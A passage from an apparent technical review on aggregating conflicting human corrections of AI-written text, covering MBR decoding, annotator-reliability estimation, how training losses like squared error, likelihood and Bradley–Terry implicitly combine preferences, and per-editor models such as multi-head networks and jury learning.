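*C* is now the set of candidates, *p*ᵢ is the probability that version *v*ᵢ is the correct one, and *R*(*c*, *v*ᵢ) is the score *c* would get if *v*ᵢ were correct. If all versions are equally probable and the score is the negative of the distance, the result is the medoid. The set of candidates can differ from the set of versions used to score them, and the score can reward something other than closeness.

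In *Minimum Bayes' Risk Decoding for System Combination of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, Raina and Gales combined three automatic correctors. They scored each candidate correction by the edits it shared with each system's output, treating the three outputs as equally probable. On the 50 student essays, the best single system had an F0.5 of 56.8. Choosing one of the three outputs for each sentence raised this to 59.7. Keeping the edits that at least two systems made did slightly better, at 60.6.

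They then added the voted texts to the candidates, so that a combination could be chosen if it matched the systems' outputs better than any single output did. This scored 60.4 on the essays. They also tried a search that started from the edits all three systems shared and added others one at a time as long as the expected score rose. It scored 61.1. Allowing any edit proposed by any system let in too many bad ones, so Raina and Gales limited the search to edits with at least two votes. On the other two test sets, the search did not beat the best result from adding the voted texts. They suspect that raising the expected score eventually stops helping, because a text that agrees with three imperfect systems isn't necessarily correct.

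The choice of score matters as much as the choice of candidates. On the essays, rewarding recall gave 58% precision and 47% recall, while rewarding precision gave 69% precision and 34% recall. The same effect appears in the single sentence of the running example, where the scores below compare the three texts produced by edit voting with the ten editors' versions. Each editor's change to the adjectives counts as one edit, and A7, who made no edits, contributes a score of zero.

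| Candidate | Average F0.5 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| plays a vital important role | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| plays a vital role | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| plays a vitally role | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The sentence that leaves the error in has the highest F0.5, and the ungrammatical one has the highest recall, so selecting by either metric would miss the good sentence in the middle. If a developer adds voted texts to the candidates, the result may be a text that nobody wrote, so the developer needs another way to reject broken sentences.

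### Estimating who is reliable

So far every editor has had the same weight. If some are more careful than others, their versions should count for more, but a developer often has no answer key to test them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had this problem with patient records, where the true response may be unavailable. Their method estimates the correct answers and each observer's error rates together:

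1. Start with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's.
2. Compare each person's answers with the provisional ones to estimate how often that person makes mistakes.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three editors mark 100 phrases as faulty or fine, and both answers are equally common. All three agree on 47 phrases. Editor 1 disagrees with the other two on 11, and editors 2 and 3 are each alone on 21. Editor 1 therefore matches the majority 89% of the time, and the others each match it 79% of the time.

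Editor 1 disagrees with both other editors on 11 phrases. The chance of this pattern is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.11 if the majority is right and 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.89 if editor 1 is right, which makes the majority's answer 64% probable. In the next round, editors 2 and 3 therefore get only partial credit for these phrases, and their estimated accuracy falls. The estimates eventually settle at 95% for editor 1 and 70% for each of the others. Editor 1's answer to the 11 phrases is then 78% probable, even though the other two editors rejected it.

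The evidence for this is that editors 2 and 3 each agree with editor 1 on 68 phrases but with each other on only 58. If all three make their mistakes independently, the best explanation is that editor 1 makes the fewest.

The full model has a separate error rate for each way of confusing one answer with another. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* applies it to people who choose the meaning of a word in a sentence. In one example, two of three annotators choose meaning 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11. Meaning 1 is rare, the two who chose it often do so by mistake, and the third, who chose another meaning, seldom misses it. Because the model accounts for these tendencies, a person with a consistent bias can still supply useful information.

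This method works for questions with a few fixed answers, but it fails for whole texts because it learns from exact matches. In the running example, only A2 and A4 match, and no two versions of the "nutshell" sentence do. The method then cannot distinguish an editor with an unusual but correct wording from one who typed nonsense. Comparing single edits still underrates competent editors. When Bryant and Ng scored each editor's corrections against those of one other editor, the average F0.5 was 45.9. It rose to 72.6 when they compared each sentence with the closest of nine other versions.

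### Replacing matches with distances

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only the distances between annotations. Near matches get partial credit, and the same method can handle translations, marked passages or boxes drawn on a picture, given a suitable distance measure for each.

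They compare three ways of using the distances. The first is the medoid, chosen separately for each item. The second calculates each person's average distance from everyone else over the whole dataset and always takes the answer of the available person with the lowest average. The third, multidimensional annotation scaling, combines the two kinds of information. It places the annotations of one item as points in a space, with the unknown correct answer at the origin:

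*D*(*u*, *v*) ~ Normal(‖*x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ‖, *σ*)

*x*ᵤ ~ Normal(0, *γ*ᵤ*δI*)

In the first line, the points *x*ᵤ and *x*ᵥ for annotators *u* and *v* must lie about as far apart as their annotations do, with *σ* as the margin of error. In the second, *γ*ᵤ is annotator *u*'s error over the whole dataset, *δ* is the difficulty of the item, and *I* means that all directions count equally. Annotations by people with a small *γ* and annotations in a tight group end up nearer the origin. The method returns the annotation nearest the origin.

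Braylan and colleagues tested these methods on crowd translations from Japanese into English, with about ten translations of each of 450 sentences. Most of the translators were native Japanese speakers, some of them beginners in English. The researchers also used two datasets of marked text. In one, people marked descriptions of patients in medical abstracts, and in the other, they marked names in news articles. The translation scores measure overlap with an existing translation, and the scores for marked passages weight precision and recall equally.

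| Method | Translation J1 | Translation T1 | Translation T2 | Medical abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.567 | 0.609 |
| Vote on each word | – | – | – | 0.645 | – |
| Medoid | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.228 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| Person closest to the others overall | 0.216 | 0.237 | 0.236 | 0.672 | 0.768 |
| Multidimensional scaling | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.686 | 0.778 |
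| The same, with some known answers | 0.292 | 0.251 | 0.266 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Best annotation, chosen with the answer key | 0.493 | 0.367 | 0.355 | 0.818 | 0.821 |

The largest gain comes from using several people's work. The medoid, which doesn't require knowing who wrote what, beats a random annotator by a wide margin on every dataset. Weighting by reliability adds little on most datasets and makes the result worse on J1. The last row shows how far the methods fall short of the best available version. On J1, the best of the ten or so translations scored 0.493 on average, and no method without the answer key scored above 0.292.

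The distance measure could be improved. Braylan and colleagues measured overlap in short sequences of words, much as edit distance does, so two good translations that use different words count as far apart. A similar method by another researcher, which measures distance partly with a language model's representation of the sentences, scored 0.282 on T2, compared with 0.241 for multidimensional scaling.

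Some annotations can also be merged. For a marked passage, a program can take a weighted median of the places where people started and stopped marking. Free text can't be merged this way, so for translations Braylan and colleagues only select. Even for the medical abstracts, merging the boundaries scored lower (0.673) than grouping marks of the same passage and selecting one person's mark from each group (0.691). On the news articles, selecting within groups scored 0.789, against 0.778 for taking one person's complete set of marks. The news result is evidence against insisting on whole versions when the parts are largely independent, as names in an article are.

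In simulations with fewer than five annotators per item, weighting annotators by estimated reliability brought little benefit in most cases and sometimes did harm, because the estimates were too poor. With five or more, it helped when ability varied widely or most annotators were good. Few AI outputs have that many editors, and when there is only one, these methods have no distances between editors' versions to calculate.

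Braylan and colleagues also advise aggregating only when annotators have little systematic bias, the instructions are clear, and the task is more objective than subjective. Combining annotators' work may amplify a bias they share. Aggregation also discards all but one answer, when a subjective task may have a large range of equally valid answers worth keeping. Their scaling model assumes a single best answer at the origin, but they acknowledge that even translation can have several. Correcting a typing error in an AI output easily meets all three conditions, but making a paragraph more persuasive probably meets none of them.

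### When the best editors are outnumbered

The main objection to learning reliability from agreement is that it underrates competent people who are in the minority. Suppose there are again three editors and 100 phrases, but editor 1 is always right and the other two have learned the same mistaken rule. All three agree on 50 phrases, editor 1 is alone on 30, and editors 2 and 3 are alone on 10 each, so their true accuracies are 100%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene's method, with one accuracy per editor as before, estimates these at 63%, 89% and 89%. On the 30 phrases where the majority is wrong, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 97%. A plain majority vote would make the same 30 mistakes, but it wouldn't rate the best editor lowest.

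The method goes wrong because it treats mistakes as independent. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing, and that difficult items tend to produce shared mistakes. They also warn that the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators are consistently wrong.

In simulations by Braylan and colleagues, weighting brought almost no gain when poor annotators predominated, even for rankings and points marked on images, where many answers are possible. With five or more annotators, rankings scored 0.908 with weights and 0.907 without, and marked points scored 0.419 with weights and 0.418 without. The simulations tested the idea that poor annotators matter less in complex work because their answers are more varied. A translation, for example, can be wrong in many ways, so poor translators should differ from one another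 while good ones stay close together.

The reply is even weaker for corrections. Careless translators each produce their own bad translation, but careless editors all leave the text unchanged, so their versions match word for word. Careful editors repair the error in different ways, as eight of the ten did with "vital important", so the distances between versions make the careful editors look unreliable.

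A developer could reduce this effect by deciding first whether a phrase needs changing and then how, as in the two-step vote on "vital important". They could apply Dawid and Skene's method to the first question, then choose the medoid only among versions that change the phrase. This would rule out the version A9 might have written, which leaves "plays" and the adjectives unchanged. It would not help when only one expert notices an error.

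The more general remedy is to include some *gold items*, texts for which the developer already has a trusted correction. Braylan and colleagues replaced the error score learned from agreement with one based on each annotator's average distance from the gold answers. In a simulation with grammatical analyses of sentences, where most annotators were poor, the model without gold items rated the worst annotators as the most reliable. Adding gold items reversed the ranking. On real data, they used 10% of the items as gold. The largest gain, from 0.246 to 0.292, was on J1, the dataset where they suspect skilled translators were in the minority.

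Experts have to prepare gold items, and every editor has to correct some of them. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, warn that gold standards are often biased and almost always noisy. For free text, a single trusted version also penalizes good editors who would have worded it differently. Bryant and Ng found that the same automatic corrector had an F0.5 of 30.7 when A3's corrections served as the reference and 23.7 when A7's did. Collecting several trusted versions of each gold item, and scoring an editor against the closest one, would make the test fairer to people with different styles. It would also multiply the experts' work, so a developer may prefer fewer gold items with more versions of each.

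## Training on every correction and letting the loss average them

A developer can avoid estimating which editors are reliable by putting every correction into the training data unchanged. This also happens by default when a company pools its edit logs.

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained on pooled corrections of medical notes from Abridge, whose software summarizes recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes had corrected the notes as part of their ordinary work, without special instructions. The training set combined 70 notes, ten from each of seven physicians. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether a given edit fixed an error or reflected the user's taste.

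The main argument for pooling is that it keeps every correction, including those that only one expert thought of. A vote drops corrections that too few people made, and the medoid drops every version but one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four people mark the passages they liked or disliked in the same model responses, and the four rarely marked exactly the same passages. The researchers treat this variation as information about the range of preferences a model should accommodate, not as noise.

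A developer who pools corrections still chooses a rule for settling conflicts by choosing a loss, since An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences. The most common losses handle the ten versions of the running example very differently. Raw logs also give the most weight to whoever corrects the most outputs, which Yao and colleagues avoided by taking the same number of notes from each physician.

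### Squared error gives the mean

When corrections are numbers, developers often train with squared error. If *n* editors give the values *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the loss for an answer *a* is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a* − *a*ᵢ)²

This is lowest when *a* is the mean of the editors' values. For ratings, that is usually a sensible summary.

Averaging conflicting corrections to a robot's movement can cause a crash. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a lamp post, and one person corrects its path by one meter to the left while another corrects it by one meter to the right. Going straight is one meter from each correction, so its average squared error is 1. Going left matches one correction but is two meters from the other, so its average squared error is 2. A model trained to minimize squared error therefore steers the robot into the lamp post. More data will not help if people keep splitting evenly, and even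 if six in ten choose left, the average path is only 20 centimeters to the left.

The amount of editing can be averaged this way, although sentences can't. Misra and colleagues train their cost model with squared error, so it learns the average amount of editing a text receives. In the running example, the ten editors changed the source text by 3.2 words on average.

Choosing a better text also requires knowing how much editing other drafts would need. If each editor would turn any draft into their own version, the expected amount of editing for a draft is its average distance to the ten versions. This is lowest for the median text, "plays a vital important role". Minimizing the average amount of editing therefore selects the same phrase that eight editors changed.

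### Likelihood training gives a mixture

Language models usually learn from corrected texts by imitation, which amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy

−Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log π(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the share of editors who wrote version *v* and π(*v*) is the probability the model gives it. The minimum is at π(*v*) = *p*(*v*). A perfectly fitted model therefore gives "plays a vital role" a probability of 20%, because A2 and A4 both wrote it, and each of the other eight texts 10%.

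If a developer samples from this model, users get each version as often as the editors wrote it. They get the unchanged source text 10% of the time and a sentence that still contains "vital important" 20% of the time. This is harmless when the versions are equally good, but the model also reproduces mistakes and omissions as often as the editors made them.

Greedy decoding turns the mixture into one answer, word by word. The probabilities come from counting the versions that Bryant and Ng collected.

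| Text so far | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| Social media | plays 6/10, has 2/10, play 1/10, is 1/10 |
| Social media plays | a 5/6, an 1/6 |
| Social media plays a | vital 4/5, vitally 1/5 |
| Social media plays a vital | role 2/4, and 1/4, comma 1/4 |

The result is "Social media plays a vital role in our lives today". Its probability is 6/10 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.2, the share of editors who wrote it.

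Greedy decoding works here like a series of votes in which editors drop out once their version differs from the text chosen so far. Ten editors vote on the verb, six on the article, five on the next word and four on the last choice. A10 also deleted "important", but that deletion has no influence because A10 had kept "has been playing" and so dropped out at the verb. The same deletion did count in the voting on single edits.

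Word order can therefore decide the output. Suppose four of seven editors start with "plays" and continue in four different ways, while the other three all write the same sentence starting with "has played". Greedy decoding follows "plays" and produces a sentence that only one editor wrote, although three agreed on another. A search for the most probable complete text would find the sentence those three wrote.

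A perfectly fitted model never produces "a vitally role", because it takes all the preceding words into account and the only word that follows "plays a vitally" is "important". Its output is always one of the editors' versions, which is an advantage over voting on single edits.

Real models have to generalize to new texts, and once they do, they can produce hybrids of different editors' corrections. Suppose a model has learned how often editors choose each verb and each adjective phrase, but not which ones they combine. Then 38% of the time, it writes a sentence that none of the ten editors wrote. Some of these are good, such as "is playing a vital role", but the most common, at 12%, is "plays a vital important role".

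Distant passages are probably harder to keep consistent. In the earlier example of an answer headed "three causes", some editors dropped the first cause and others dropped the last. A perfectly fitted model that starts with the first cause under the heading "two causes" will leave out the last one. A weaker model may include all three because it doesn't match the list to its heading.

Yao and colleagues extend likelihood training by using the source text as well. Their method raises the probability of the words an editor kept or added and lowers the probability of those the editor changed or deleted. If *K* editors keep a word of the source text and *D* do not, and all terms have equal weight, the loss on that word is

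−*K* log *p* − *D* log(1 − *p*)

This loss is lowest at *p* = *K*/(*K* + *D*), so the vote on each word becomes a probability. That probability is 0.7 for both "vital" and "important", for the same reason that a majority vote on edits keeps both words.

On the medical notes, the method did slightly better than likelihood training on the corrected texts alone, raising the overlap with users' own corrections from 57.8 to 58.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain comes from showing the model what users removed. The researchers did not test whether the method resolves conflicts between physicians.

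### Comparisons give Borda count

A developer can also use the corrections to train a reward model, which gives each output *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person prefers *y* to *z* with probability

P(*y* ≻ *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

With two outputs, some pair of scores fits any split of opinion that isn't unanimous. With three or more, there may be no scores that fit all the comparisons, so training produces a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this compromise ranks the outputs by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an output to each of the others.

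Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every output *y*, this means that

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of P(*y* ≻ *z*)

The right side is the Borda count of *y*. The left side is *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) is the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all *z*. The function *f* is the same for every output and increases with *t*, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

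The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a model that can give each output any score, and pairs drawn at random from one pool of candidates. In practice, reward model training meets these conditions only approximately.

The ranking can go against a majority. Suppose five editors compare three ways of finishing "Social media plays". Three of them put "a vital role" first, "a vitally important role" second and "a vital important role" last. The other two insist on keeping the word "important", so they put "a vitally important role" first, the faulty "a vital important role" second and "a vital role" last.

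| Text | Preferred to "vital" | Preferred to "vitally important" | Preferred to "vital important" | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a vital role | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| a vitally important role | 2 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| a vital important role | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Most of the editors prefer "a vital role" to "a vitally important role", but the reward model ranks the longer phrase higher because no editor puts it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability, and connect it with the classic criticism that Borda count can favor bland options.

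The next stage of training can magnify a small difference in score. When developers train a writing model to raise the reward while staying close to its earlier behavior, the ideal result is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*k*·*r*(*y*))

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and *k* sets the weight of the reward. If the two leading texts start equally probable, the 0.31 difference in their rewards becomes odds of about 21 to 1 when *k* is 10. The writing model then produces "a vitally important role" almost every time, whereas likelihood training would have preserved the mixture.

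Many developers first take the majority's choice in each pair and train only on that. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda count to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Apart from ties, every P(*y* ≻ *z*) is now 0 or 1, so an option's average is the share of contests it wins. In the example, "a vital role" wins two contests, "a vitally important role" wins one and the faulty phrase wins none, so a preprocessing step that looks like noise removal has reversed the order of the top two.

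Borda count also depends on which texts people compare. In the table, the faulty phrase raises the count for "a vitally important role" because everyone ranks the faulty phrase below it. If the faulty phrase makes up less than a fifth of the candidates and the other two texts are equally common, "a vital role" has the higher count. Halpern and colleagues warn that a language model may produce many near-copies of one answer, so each text's share of the candidates can reflect how the developer sampled them more than what people want.

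Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one output to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant benefit greatly from the information. Averaging everyone's benefit would keep it in the answer, but a reward model trained on comparisons scores the answer without it higher. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The reward model's ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when individual deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every output and meet a mild technical condition. This is plausible for random mistakes but less so for real differences in what people need.

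To make such conflicts visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each output. They tested it on pooled comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The outputs explained 53% of the variation in the scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on each set separately. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that the pooled data contain competing standards.

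### The comparisons that edits leave out

The Borda result describes data in which people compare the candidates with each other, but each correction only pairs a new version with the source text. The nine different texts in the running example could form 36 pairs, and the corrections cover eight of those pairs.

A reward model fitted to these pairs learns very little about the versions. Every version wins every comparison with the source text, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, and it has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by penalizing large scores. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared scores, the running example gives the following result.

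| Text | Pairs in which it beats the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| plays a vital role | 2 | 0.30 |
| each of the other seven changed versions | 1 | 0.17 |
| source text | – | −1.45 |

"Plays a vital role" ranks first only because two people happened to write it. The other seven versions tie, even though A9's "is playing a vital important role" keeps the phrase that A6 corrected. In a longer text, every version is usually different, so all of them would tie.

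Assuming that each editor prefers their own version to everyone else's does not help. "Plays a vital role" would beat each of the others two votes to one, and the other seven versions would again tie. The assumption is also doubtful, since an editor who sees a colleague's version may like it better.

The comparisons also lose approvals. A7 contributes no pair, so the data look like a unanimous vote of nine against the source text. If 95 of 100 users accept an output and five change it, the comparisons record five votes against the output and none for it. Imitation keeps the 95 approvals as 95 copies of the output, and cost keeps them as 95 costs of zero.

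A reward model trained on corrections of thousands of different outputs can apply what it learns from one to another. If editors often delete redundant words, it may come to prefer "a vital role" to "a vital important role" without training on that comparison. But it learns what distinguishes edited texts from unedited ones, which may be a poor guide for choosing between two edited texts. A revision also doesn't show how much the text improved, as CH-Wang and colleagues point out, so changing a comma and rewriting the whole text each count as one win.

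The same problem affects Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the writing model on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO also works poorly when the two texts in a pair are nearly identical. Yao and colleagues note that DPO penalizes the whole rejected text, although most of its words also appear in the corrected one. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO sometimes made their model degenerate badly when each pair differed by a single revision. They consider how to train on revisions in a principled way an open question.

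Such pairs can still be very useful for reducing a model's faults. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, people marked passages they disliked and a language model rewrote them. Human judges then compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Training data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Imitation of the rewritten texts | 1377 |
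| Pairs of two sampled responses | 1465 |
| Pairs of original and fully rewritten response | 1612 |

Training on pairs of the original and rewritten responses, using a relative of DPO designed for such pairs, brought a large improvement, while imitation alone brought none. The ratings come from only 263 comparisons, so smaller differences between methods are uncertain. Each rewrite followed one person's feedback, so the experiment did not test how to choose between conflicting revisions.

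To rank the versions, a developer has to collect the missing comparisons between them. Some editors could choose between two colleagues' versions, or receive a colleague's version as their draft. If A6 changes A2's "a vital role" to "a vitally important role" and A2 changes it back, the conflict appears in the data.

### When imitation, comparison and cost work

Misra and colleagues analyze what a model can learn from users' edits in each of the three forms. Their theory rests on an assumption about how users edit. Let *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user turns draft *y* into *y′*, and let π\* be the ideal writing model. The *balance equation* requires that

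*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

If the ideal model writes *y′* three times as often as *y*, users must turn *y* into *y′* three times as often as they turn *y′* into *y*. Misra and colleagues show that under this condition the Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs of drafts and edited texts, which justifies using DPO on them. The argument needs edits in both directions, so it applies to users who correct many different drafts, not to ten people who correct the same one.

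They also assume that a user writes the ideal model's most probable text with probability at least γ, whatever the draft. The two assumptions imply that each round of editing removes at least a fraction γ of the distance between the current model's outputs and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.25, at most 75% of the distance remains after one round and at most 32% after four.

The theory covers edits by groups as well as individuals, but the balance equation is hard to satisfy when a group's members want different things. Suppose again that each of the ten editors would turn any draft into their own version. A randomly chosen editor then changes "a vitally important role" to "a vital role" twice as often as the reverse, because two editors want the shorter text and one wants the longer. The balance equation therefore holds only if the ideal model is the same mixture of the ten versions that likelihood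 training learns.

But Misra and colleagues define the ideal model by its expected editing cost *c*:

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β)

where π₀ is again the original model and β limits how far the new model may move from it. By this definition, "plays a vital important role" must have some probability, and a high one unless the original model rarely writes it, because its expected cost is the lowest of all. By the balance equation its probability must be zero, because no editor would ever write it. Both cannot be true, so guarantees that rely on the balance equation do not apply to these ten editors.

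For users who do fit the assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove that no single form of training is always best. Imitation learns efficiently and needs no reverse edits, but some error can remain however much data there is. The limit on this error is roughly proportional to (1 − γ)·*D*, where *D* is the distance between the original model and the ideal one, so it is higher when users tend to leave corrections half finished.

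Learning from comparisons leaves no such error, but it needs enough data to cover the texts the new model might write. Learning from cost requires a cost function simple enough to learn and an original model that produces good texts reasonably often. The proof for cost does not use the balance equation, so it can hold even when editors disagree. The model then learns to minimize the average amount of editing, which in the running example favors the median text.

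Because the best form depends on the users, Misra and colleagues also combine them. Their early ensemble trains one model on a weighted sum of the imitation and comparison losses. Their late ensemble first trains separate models by imitation, by DPO and with the combined loss, and then chooses among them while serving users. It tries each model once. At each later request *t*, it uses the model with the lowest value of

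*C*/*N* − α√(log *t* / *N*)

where *C* is the total editing cost of that model's outputs so far, *N* is the number of times it has been used and α controls how much the method explores. The second term favors models with few trials, so that one unlucky result doesn't rule a model out.

Misra and colleagues tested these methods on writing emails and summarizing articles, with language models playing the users. Each of the four types of article had its own hidden list of preferences, such as a brief text or a second-person narrative, which the writing model had to infer from edits. A "strong" user corrected a draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user corrected it to satisfy only some of the preferences. Each training set contained either 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, all from one kind of user. The test always used the strong user, on 200 new requests.

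The numbers are average edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

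The results for imitation fit the theory. On summaries, imitation nearly halved the cost when trained on the strong user's edits but hardly helped when trained on the weak user's partial edits. DPO did better than imitation with both weak users. With strong users, it did better than imitation on emails but much worse on summaries, where it also did worse than the original model. DPO and the early ensemble tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring the cost. They did not test learning from cost because it was too hard to implement.

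The early ensemble was by far the best single model on summaries, but on emails it barely improved on the original model after training on weak users. Misra and colleagues also measured each method's worst gap to the best method. The gap was 0.159 for the late ensemble and 0.161 for the early ensemble, which made both much more dependable than imitation (0.58) or DPO (0.87). The pattern was similar when a different language model simulated the user at test time.

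These simulated users had compatible preferences. The weak user asked for less at a time than the strong one, but the same text would have satisfied both. If users' preferences did conflict, the late ensemble would still favor the model with the lowest average editing cost. If 60% of users want bullet points and 40% want full paragraphs, it may settle on a model that writes bullet points for everyone, leaving the other 40% to make the same correction every time.

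## A separate model for each editor

A *per-editor model* predicts how a particular person or group would correct a text. If 60% of a company's users prefer bullet points and 40% prefer full paragraphs, the company doesn't have to choose one format for everyone, as long as the model's input identifies the user. It can give each user the version that user would have written, or predict everyone's corrections and then combine them.

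In the running example, no sentence matches more than two of the ten versions, so any single training target differs from what at least eight editors wrote. Some of the differences between the editors are predictable. Over the 50 essays, A1 made more than twice as many edits as A7. A model given the editor's identity can learn to make fewer edits for A7, while a model trained on the pooled corrections learns one mixture for everybody.

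Training a separate model for each editor works only if people have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each judgment in writing. Given one judgment and its explanation, a classifier identified the person who wrote it 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Given the average of fifty, it was right 96% of the time. The habits were real but only faintly visible in a single text, because most of what people write depends on the material in front of them.

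Researchers developed the main designs between 2021 and 2024, mostly for labeling tasks such as deciding whether a comment is hateful. Labels are easier to predict than edits because there are only a few to choose from, so a design that works for labels may not work for edits.

### A shared network with one output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave one language model a separate output layer, or *head*, for each annotator. The shared part of the network turns a text *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*). The head for annotator *a* then gives each label *y* a probability:

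P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = softmax(*W*ₐ*h*(*x*) + *b*ₐ)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The network learns each annotator's *W*ₐ and *b*ₐ from that annotator's labels alone, and it learns the shared part from everyone's labels. Most annotators label only some of the texts, so the training loss includes only the labels that exist.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators had labeled the posts as hate speech or not, with at least three per post. The models had to predict the majority's label. F1 is a score that weights precision and recall equally.

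| Model | F1 | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Eighteen separate models, then a vote | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared network with eighteen heads, then a vote | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Predicting each annotator's label and then taking a majority vote worked better than training on the majority label, even though the test measured agreement with the majority. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but have different annotators, most may find it offensive in one post and not in the other, even if every annotator is consistent. Edit logs have the same weakness because different editors correct different outputs.

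The eighteen separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train a whole model. Heads can also have too little data. On a second dataset, with 82 annotators and six emotions, the heads did better than the single model on only two emotions. Some annotators had never used the label their head was supposed to learn. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

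Disagreement among the heads also helps identify doubtful decisions. On the hate speech data, the variance of their predictions averaged 0.05 when the vote was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, out of a possible 0.25. A company could use a similar measure to send disputed corrections to a person.

Training a separate model for each editor requires a record of who made each correction. Xu, Theune and Braun, in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, trained one model per annotator on two datasets and compared the combined predictions with those of a single model trained on the distribution of labels. With eight identified annotators, the separate models came closer to the real distribution (a cross-entropy of 0.68 against 0.98 for the single model, where lower is better), although that dataset was small, which hurt the single model. With anonymous annotators, the separate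 models did worse (0.97 against 0.76), because "annotator 1" was a different person from one text to the next. A company that strips user identities from its edit logs before training therefore probably can't use this method.

### Choosing a jury

Training a separate head for each annotator takes many labels from each one. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses *embeddings*, short lists of numbers that the network learns for each annotator and for each group the annotator belongs to, such as a gender or political affiliation. The network combines these numbers with its representation of the text, so what it learns from one person can improve its predictions for similar people.

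The data were 107,620 online comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Most of these people had rated only about 20 comments. On new comments, a model that ignored who was rating missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's groups as an input reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity as well reduced it to 0.61. The model that ignored who was rating was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The model that used both inputs had errors of 0.65 and 0.62 for these groups.

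A developer then sets the jury's composition, for example six women and six men, or particular people. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries and analyzed sixteen of them. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries as in the dataset. The juries disagreed with a standard classifier on 14% of the comments.

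### Describing an editor's preferences in words

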